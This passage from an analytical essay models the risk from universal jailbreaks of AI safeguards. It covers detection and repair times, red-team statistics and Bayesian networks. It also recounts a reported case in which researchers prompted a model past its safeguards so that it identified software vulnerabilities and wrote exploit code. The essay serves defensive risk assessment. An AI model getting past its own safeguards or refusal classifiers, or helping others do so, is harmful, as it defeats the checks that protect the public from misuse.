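A claim can fail while the risk stays acceptable. If a replacement account in the invented example takes 1.5 days instead of the two the developer assumed, the claim about how long bans delay users is false. But evasion still takes 50 days, and the uplift is 0.047, just below the limit of 0.05. The developer's argument no longer holds for now, but the assistant isn't yet too dangerous to offer.

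The argument needs continual updating. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which explains the safety case for a wider audience, says that developers may have to revisit their assumptions as threats and capabilities change. Many of the claims also depend on expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The model may be most useful for showing which measurements to repeat. When accounts get cheaper, the developer has to repeat the ban evaluation and the main red-teaming, but not the estimates of *p_none* and *D*, since the price of an account affects neither.

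## Detection, repair and the time a weakness stays open

The safety case includes a promise to correct a dangerous deployment soon after the developer notices it. The harm from a weak layer therefore depends on both how weak it is and how long it stays weak. A jailbreak that the developer blocks within hours may never help anyone finish an attack, but the same jailbreak could do a lot of harm if it works for months.

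### Weighting two rates by time

The simplest model gives the stack two states, normal and degraded. Each state has its own yearly rate of harm, and the model weights the two rates by the time the stack spends in each state:

average risk = (1 − f) × normal rate + f × degraded rate

Here *f* is the share of the year in which the stack is degraded. If *n* weaknesses appear each year and each stays open for *d* days, then *f* = *nd*/365. The *d* days consist of detection time, which lasts until the developer knows about the weakness, and repair time, which lasts until a fix is in place.

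In the invented example, attackers are expected to succeed 0.038 times a year when evading the safeguards takes 60 days, and 0.134 times when it takes ten. Suppose three universal jailbreaks a year each cut the evasion time from 60 days to ten. If each stays open for ten days, the safeguards are weakened for 8% of the year and the expected number of successes is 0.046. If each stays open for 60 days, they are weakened for 49% of the year and the expected number is 0.085.

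The extra risk depends on the total number of days that weaknesses stay open, so one jailbreak that goes unnoticed for 150 days adds as much risk as 15 that last ten days each. A developer that knows only its typical repair time can badly underestimate the risk, because one slow case may add more than all the fast ones combined.

Jailbreaks that appear at random will sometimes overlap. If a second jailbreak adds nothing while the first still works, then

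f = 1 − e^(−nd/365)

If each weakness stays open for 60 days, this correction lowers *f* from 49% to 39% and the expected number of successes from 0.085 to 0.075. If each stays open for only ten days, the correction is negligible.

### Slow attacks and fast ones

The formula switches to the higher rate on the day a jailbreak appears and back to the normal rate on the day of the repair. But the higher rate, 0.134, applies to attackers who have the jailbreak throughout their attempt. Even they need ten days for evasion and 20 for the work, so nobody can start and finish in ten days. If the evasion comes first, because attackers have to learn the method and set up accounts, a jailbreak that stops working after ten days gets them no answers. The expected number of successes then stays at 0.038, and the formula's 0.046 is too high.

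The result changes if attackers make progress from the first day and keep it after the repair. If the evasion is spread evenly over the requests, an attempt might take 80 days normally and 30 with the jailbreak. In ten days with the jailbreak, an attacker completes a third of the attempt instead of an eighth. Unless he was nearly done, he finishes about 17 days sooner. People who started weeks before the jailbreak appeared also benefit. Adding up over all starting dates gives 0.050 successes a year, slightly more than the formula's 0.046. The formula therefore overstates slow harms only if attackers can keep little of what they gain during a short opening.

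The formula gives too low a figure for attacks that need only a few answers. With 20 attempts a year, an average of about half an attempt starts in any ten-day period. But the invented attackers keep trying for 54 days on average, so about three are already at work on any given day. The formula leaves out these three, and anyone who was waiting for a jailbreak before starting. If they need only a few answers, they can get them within hours of the jailbreak appearing, so repairing the weakness in ten days instead of 60 would help little.

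### Attackers who are already halfway

Clymer and colleagues model the timing by simulating a deployment in which attempts start at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards. From then on, attackers keep the progress they have made, measured by their current chance of success, and advance as fast as someone with the pre-mitigation model.

If the jailbreak appears *J* days into his attempt, the simulation looks for the day *u* on which he would have had the same chance without safeguards:

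p_pre(u) = p_post(J)

His chance *t* days after the jailbreak is then *p_pre(u + t)*.

For example, suppose an attacker's chance of success grows steadily and reaches 1% after 20 days without safeguards or 80 days with them. After 40 days with safeguards, his chance is 0.5%, the same as after 10 days without them. If the jailbreak appears at that point, he progresses as if there were no safeguards, and his chance reaches 1% ten days later.

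The paper's pseudo-code gives a different answer because it counts earlier progress twice. It calculates *p_pre(u + t)*, which already includes everything the attacker achieved before the jailbreak, and then adds his earlier chance again. In the example, this gives 1.5% instead of 1%. His chance also jumps from 0.5% to 1% when the jailbreak appears, before he has sent any requests. Removing the added term corrects the error.

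The mistake overstates the risk, so it at least errs toward caution. The code behind the published results may or may not contain it. If it does, the corrected risk would take longer to reach the developer's limit.

In the published example, the risk climbs after the jailbreak, crosses the limit after three months and then levels off. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer responds within one month, so it has time to restrict access even if it can't repair the safeguards. But they call the month arbitrary, and the three months come from example parameters. In the safety case, the month starts when the developer identifies the growing risk, which would leave two months in this example to notice the jailbreak, but in a footnote the month includes the time needed to notice it.

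Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such fast threats to future work.

The simulation rests on three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like the pre-mitigation model.
- The speed at which an attacker's chance of success grows depends only on his current chance and on the assistant.
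- The jailbreak does not change how many attempts people make or when they start.

The first assumption is cautious, since many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The second is doubtful, because two attackers with the same chance of success may benefit very differently. For example, a model's answers may help someone who has a laboratory but no instructions more than someone who has instructions but no laboratory. The second assumption also fails if the chance of success stays at zero until the work is complete, as in the earlier uplift calculations, because the simulation then treats a beginner the same as someone with one day of work left. Measuring progress by the share of requests answered would avoid this problem.

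The third assumption is the least cautious, because a widely reported jailbreak may attract people who would not otherwise try. If attempts started at twice the usual rate while a jailbreak worked, the degraded rate in the two-state formula would be 0.268. With three ten-day jailbreaks a year, the expected number of successes would then be 0.057 a year instead of 0.046.

The simulated jailbreak also keeps working until the end of the run. To estimate the harm from a jailbreak that lasts a month, an analyst would have to add a repair date to the simulation. After that date, attackers would return to the slower pace but keep the answers they already have.

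### What developers can shorten

Testing, patching and withdrawing access change different parts of the two-state formula. The table assumes three universal jailbreaks a year. Testing every 90 days finds a new weakness after 45 days on average, and repair takes 15 days unless the row gives another figure.

| Response (invented example) | Days to detect | Days to repair | Expected successes per year |
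|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 90 days | 45 | 15 | 0.085 |
| Same tests, patch within a day | 45 | 1 | 0.074 |
| Same tests, withdraw access during repairs | 45 | 15 | 0.069 |
| Test continuously | 5 | 15 | 0.054 |
| Test continuously, patch within a day | 5 | 1 | 0.043 |
| Test continuously, withdraw access during repairs | 5 | 15 | 0.038 |

Fast patching does little to reduce the risk here if the developer takes 45 days to find the weakness. Continuous testing reduces it much more, but on its own still leaves the risk slightly over the invented limit given earlier, which allows 0.05 more successes than the 0.002 that would happen without the assistant.

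In continuous testing, a red team keeps attacking the deployed system. In the safety case, its members also look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, and may spend months on one search. If they find a weakness before any attacker does, the developer can repair it before it causes harm. If testers and attackers are equally skilled and search independently, but the testers put in three times as many hours, the testers will find about three quarters of the weaknesses first. Continuous testing can therefore reduce both the detection time and *n*, the number of weaknesses that attackers get to use.

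In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, participants estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four attacks that got answers to all eight questions from the 2025 design. The only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. These figures don't measure repair time.

Bounties shorten detection time by giving outsiders a reason to report what they find, but the developer still has to judge whether each report is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. If a genuine report at first looks like a false alarm, the time spent disputing it counts as detection time.

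Records of past conversations can show who used a weakness before the developer knew about it. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to identify jailbreak attempts, according to Techlusive's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5* (2026). If a jailbreak went unnoticed for 45 days, the records from the first 15 days would be gone, and the developer would have lost its best chance of finding the people who used it then.

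Rapid patching shortens repair, but its effect is hard to test when testers rarely find jailbreaks, because the developer then has little to patch. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each jailbreak that testers find and giving the variants to different testers, so that one discovery produces several trials of the patching process. This should also help reveal patches that block little beyond the original wording. A partial fix can leave most of the risk in place. In the invented example, a patch that raises the evasion time from 10 to 22 days lowers the yearly rate only from 0.134 to 0.099.

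Experience with ordinary software suggests that a repair may have to come within days. Pogorelec (2026) reports, using data from the security company Rapid7, that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure. Jailbreaks may spread faster or slower than software exploits, so the percentage doesn't apply to them directly. An AI developer has the advantage of being able to update a model on its own servers for everyone at once, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install the fix.

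Withdrawing access lowers the rate of harm during the repair. In the last row of the table, the risk is about the same as if no jailbreak had appeared, because the assistant is unavailable for 45 days a year. This result assumes attackers can't switch to a rival's assistant. Honest users lose the service too, so a developer may prefer to switch off only the dangerous capability. None of these responses works for open weights, which a developer cannot recall.

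### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

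Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on the afternoon of 12 June and did not explain the security concern in detail. Access returned on 1 July, about 18 days later. A weakness in the safeguards led the government to order the suspension, though Anthropic considered the weakness minor.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It doesn't say when the classifier was ready, and some of the 18 days may have been spent on negotiations and government testing. The repair took at most 18 days from the order and perhaps much less. The weakness was open to the public for only about three days, because the model had just gone on sale.

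The bypass probably did little harm in those three days. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The bypass could therefore add almost nothing to an attacker's chance of success. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it names the models it compared, so anyone with the Amazon report can check the claim.

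Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A minor jailbreak may unlock only requests within the margin and so give attackers nothing dangerous. If testers count those requests as misses, the classifiers' miss probability can rise sharply while the risk hardly changes. Such a leak can still serve as an early warning, because the developer may be able to repair it before someone extends the method to more dangerous requests.

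The repair also inconveniences honest users, since the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Reducing false alarms can take longer than blocking one attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes several weeks of such work on another classifier. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. This was planned work, so an emergency repair could be faster. But the daily updates in the hypothetical safety case seem better suited to adding new examples than to this kind of redesign.

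### Promises to respond

After the suspension, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a programme for researchers to submit suspected hacking jailbreaks. It plans to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing.

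These commitments should speed up detection and get repairs started sooner, but the promise about severe jailbreaks sets no deadline for finishing a repair. The promise also takes effect only after Anthropic has confirmed the severity, which could take time. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A developer that waited for such evidence would start its repair after the harm had begun.

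In a later post, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a hacking jailbreak is. The scale adds up four scores, most of which correspond closely to quantities in the risk model.

| Score | What it measures | Closest quantity in the risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | *s₁* − *s₀*, the gain in the chance of success |
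| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | The share of an attack's requests that it gets answered |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known method into an attack | The evasion time per request |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | *h*, the share of attackers who have it |

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores therefore works roughly like multiplying the quantities behind them. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores would be, just as a factor of zero makes a product zero.

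Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's level if no quick fix is available. A jailbreak that stays open longer gives attackers more time to use it. The score for capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw at the time would have been serious, but today the gain would be zero because every vulnerability scanner detects it.

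The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar cross-company scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. A shared scale could save time after a jailbreak is reported, because the people who found it, the developer and the government would have less to argue about before the repair begins.

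A developer can also measure its response time before an emergency. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before deployment. The developer could have someone submit a working jailbreak through the ordinary reporting channel without warning the people who handle reports, then record how long they take to confirm it, block it and check the fix against edited versions. An unfamiliar attack would probably take longer, but the measured time would be a better starting estimate than an arbitrary month.

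## Uncertainty about how strong a layer is

A developer that practises its response can measure its repair time, but only from a handful of drills. Estimates of miss probabilities also come from a limited number of tests, and a layer that blocks every attack in a test can still let some through later.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers try 300 times to get past a layer and never succeed. A layer that missed 1% of attempts would block 300 in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a weaker layer would do so even less often. The testers can therefore put an upper limit of about 1% on the miss probability, with 95% confidence. For *n* clean tries, the limit is

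upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Lowering the upper limit on a layer's miss probability to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries without a miss. A cautious analyst would use the upper limit, not zero, when multiplying the layers' miss probabilities.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent. If the testers combined ten jailbreaks with 30 harmful requests each, and a jailbreak that fails on one request fails on all of them, they have made only ten independent tries, and the limit is 26%. The limit also applies only to the kind of attack they used.

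### When a new method appears

The hypothetical classifiers miss 5% of harmful requests. Suppose that figure came from 300 tests with public jailbreaks, in which 15 jailbreaks succeeded. Someone then posts a new jailbreak method on a forum, and the developer's testers try it three times and succeed each time. Adding these tries to the old results gives 18 successes in 303, or 5.9%, a small increase that hides the classifiers' failure to stop the new method in any of the three tries.

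The old tests didn't use the new method, so they don't measure how well it works. The developer should instead compare the probability of three successes under each explanation, which is 0.73 if the method works 90% of the time and about 0.0001 if it is no better than the older jailbreaks. The result is about 5,800 times as likely if the method works, so even a developer that gave the forum post only a 1% chance of being genuine should now be 98% sure that it is.

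Three tries are too few to measure the success rate, since a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row about once in 20. Suppose the testers continue and get 18 successes in 20 tries. Pooling the old and new results gives 33 in 320, or 10.3%. Because 6% of the tests used the new method, this average would be right only if 6% of attackers' requests did too.

Pooling also gives a worse estimate the more old tests the developer has run. With 3,000 old tests instead of 300, and the same 5% success rate, the pooled figure would be only 5.6%. The developer should keep the two rates separate and combine them using the mixture formula given earlier for new jailbreak methods.

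### A network of causes

A Bayesian network combines these estimates in one model. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows from causes to effects. A node's direct causes are called its parents, and each node has a table that lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies such networks to limits on cyber risk.

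A small invented network can represent the refusals and classifiers. It leaves out access controls and has these nodes:

- Skill: 20% of attackers are skilled and the rest are novices.
- New method: 30% of skilled attackers and 5% of novices have it, which makes 10% overall.
- State of each layer: normal or degraded.
- Outcome at each layer: it catches the request or misses it, depending on the layer's state and on whether the attacker has the method.
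- Harm: an attacker gets help only if both layers miss. With help, a skilled attacker succeeds 10% of the time and a novice 2%. Without help, the figures are 2% and zero.

The refusals stay normal throughout, while the classifiers can be in either state.

| Attacker (invented example) | Refusals miss | Classifiers miss, normal | Classifiers miss, degraded | Both miss, normal | Both miss, degraded |
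|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method (90%) | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.003 | 0.0675 |
| With the method (10%) | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.208 | 0.6175 |
| All attackers | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0235 | 0.1225 |

Within each of the first two rows, the layers fail independently, so their miss probabilities multiply, but this doesn't hold across all attackers. The overall miss probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05, as in the original stack, but 2.35% of requests get past both layers instead of 1%. The new method is a shared parent of both outcomes, which makes them dependent without a separate correlation coefficient and gives the developer a cause to investigate.

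When the classifiers are degraded, their overall miss probability rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5. The probability that an attacker gets help rises only by a factor of 5.2, because many of the requests that get past the refusals come from people whose method often got past the classifiers before the degradation. The probability of harm per attempt rises only by a factor of 1.8, from 0.0052 to 0.0092, because skilled attackers sometimes succeed without help.

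The same tables can be used to infer the likely cause of an effect. If a harmful answer gets past both layers while the classifiers are normal, the probability that this attacker has the new method rises from 10% to 89%. If the developer knows that the classifiers are degraded, it rises only to 50%, because the degradation could also explain the leak.

### SaferAI's cyber models

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, published a method for building much larger networks and applied it to cyberattacks. The method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, starts with a choice of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses nine scenarios, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by a leading cyber power.

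Each scenario divides the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attacker might have to enter a network, gain administrator rights, spread to other machines and encrypt the files. The model requires every step to succeed:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n − 1)

SaferAI based its estimates for a world without AI on incident data and case studies, and an expert reviewed each risk model. To estimate the effect of AI, it used two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. It asked experts to estimate each factor if a given task were the hardest the attacker's AI could reliably solve. Steps tied to the same benchmark share its score as a parent node, so a more capable AI can raise their probabilities together.

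Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. They then discussed their answers and revised them. Each expert had to make dozens of estimates per round, so SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other scenarios. The model answered as five invented specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

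SaferAI fitted a probability distribution to each estimate, then combined them using Monte Carlo sampling. This meant drawing a value for every factor, multiplying the values to get a yearly loss, and repeating the process many times. Each draw took all its values from the same expert. Mixing experts would often have multiplied one expert's high estimates by another's low ones, making the total look more certain than it was.

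In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. The email fraud scenario had the largest proportional increase. The AI-generated estimates for ransomware against small companies had this spread:

| Estimate with the best AI of autumn 2025 | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
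| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Probability that an attack succeeds | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Total loss per year | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The upper end of the range for the yearly loss is about 200 times the lower end. The most likely loss is $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million calculated for ransomware groups without AI. But the $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher, so their similarity doesn't show that AI adds nothing.

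Human experts gave much higher totals. For this scenario, their estimate of the increase due to AI was in some cases more than ten times the language model's. Their probability estimates differed from the model's by only 6% on average, but the model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes no sense if that AI can do everything the less capable one can. The experts made mistakes too, and one estimated that a factor would be only a third as large with AI as without it.

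### Where safeguards would enter

The cyber models leave out safeguards and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past safeguards or by using modified open models. SaferAI suggests that a later version could include a multiplying factor for the probability that an attacker gets this access. SaferAI left the factor out because recent reports suggested that determined attackers could get past most safeguards.

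The rest of this subsection extends SaferAI's models and is not part of them. As in the earlier formula for an attacker's chance of success, the access factor should multiply only what AI adds:

risk = R₀ + a × (R₁ − R₀)

Here *R₀* is the risk without AI, *R₁* is the risk with unrestricted access, and *a* is the probability of getting past the safeguards. The value of *a* could come from the small network above, so that a weaker classifier changes the estimated loss.

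One value of *a* doesn't fit every attacker. In the small network, skilled attackers are more likely to get help and make better use of it. Using the overall average of 0.0235 for everyone would make the estimate of the harm that AI adds 40% too low. Since each of SaferAI's scenarios has one type of attacker, each scenario could have its own *a*.

Access must also be a shared parent of all the attack steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 10% chance of success without AI and 90% with it, and one attacker in ten gets access to the AI. The chance of completing both steps is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Averaging over access separately at each step gives 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032, about a third as much. This figure is too low because it assumes the attacker could gain or lose access between steps.

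A safeguard model would also need a leak term, the standard allowance for routes to success that nobody has modelled. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity. That would be hard to defend for safeguards, because attackers look for routes that the developer missed.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

SaferAI's table lists the most likely ransomware loss as $103,297,672.4354, although the published range spans a factor of 200. Even a rounded figure can look more reliable than the guesses behind it. The range reflects how unsure the estimators are about the factors in the model, but not the possibility that the model omits something important. SaferAI also says its method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare catastrophes, because experts estimate averages and find extreme events hard to judge.

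Agreement among experts may not help much either. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and attribute it to how quickly the technology changes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies SaferAI's method to biological risk and finds the evidence too thin for a quantitative minimum threshold. Declining to give a number there seems right. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but accept that it isn't always feasible and that rating scales can be a substitute.

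The best argument for using numbers is that people can check them. If one expert calls a classifier "strong" and another calls it "adequate", it is unclear whether they disagree. If they instead put its miss probability at 0.01 and 0.2, they can look for a test that would settle the disagreement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes a similar point about predictions, that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast of tenfold damage.

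SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware model, wrote explanations to match, and gave the model to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three, but he knew that the model might contain false values. For one step, he suggested 60% instead of the false 85%; the original estimate was 50%. The test provides modest evidence that review catches large errors, since it involved only one person and one model.

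SaferAI thinks its figures can still help rank risks. Relative changes can be more reliable than totals because some errors, such as an overestimate of the damage per attack, cancel out in the ratio.

In the small network, if the share of attackers with the new method could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, then with the classifiers working normally, an attacker's probability of getting help is between 0.005 and 0.106, a 21-fold range. Degrading the classifiers multiplies that probability by between 3 and 14. This multiplier is much less uncertain than the starting probability, but still too uncertain to quote as a single number.

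Errors cancel only if they affect both sides of a comparison equally. In SaferAI's results, AI appeared to reduce the risk from spying and from ransomware against large companies. SaferAI attributes this partly to the language model's estimates that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to those estimates having narrower, more symmetric ranges than the ones for the world without AI. The difference in ranges comes from how the estimates were made, not from any effect of AI. A developer would make the same mistake if it compared a classifier's miss probability from red-teaming with an expert's guess about access controls, then spent its budget on whichever layer looked weaker.

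A ratio also can't show whether the risk is acceptable. The developer needs the total to decide that, and an estimate of the total helps only when its whole range is on one side of the limit. SaferAI's range for ransomware against small companies is well below a limit of $5 billion a year, but it doesn't show whether the loss exceeds $100 million. Even concluding that the loss is below $5 billion would be hasty, because the range comes from the language model and the human experts' estimates were much higher.
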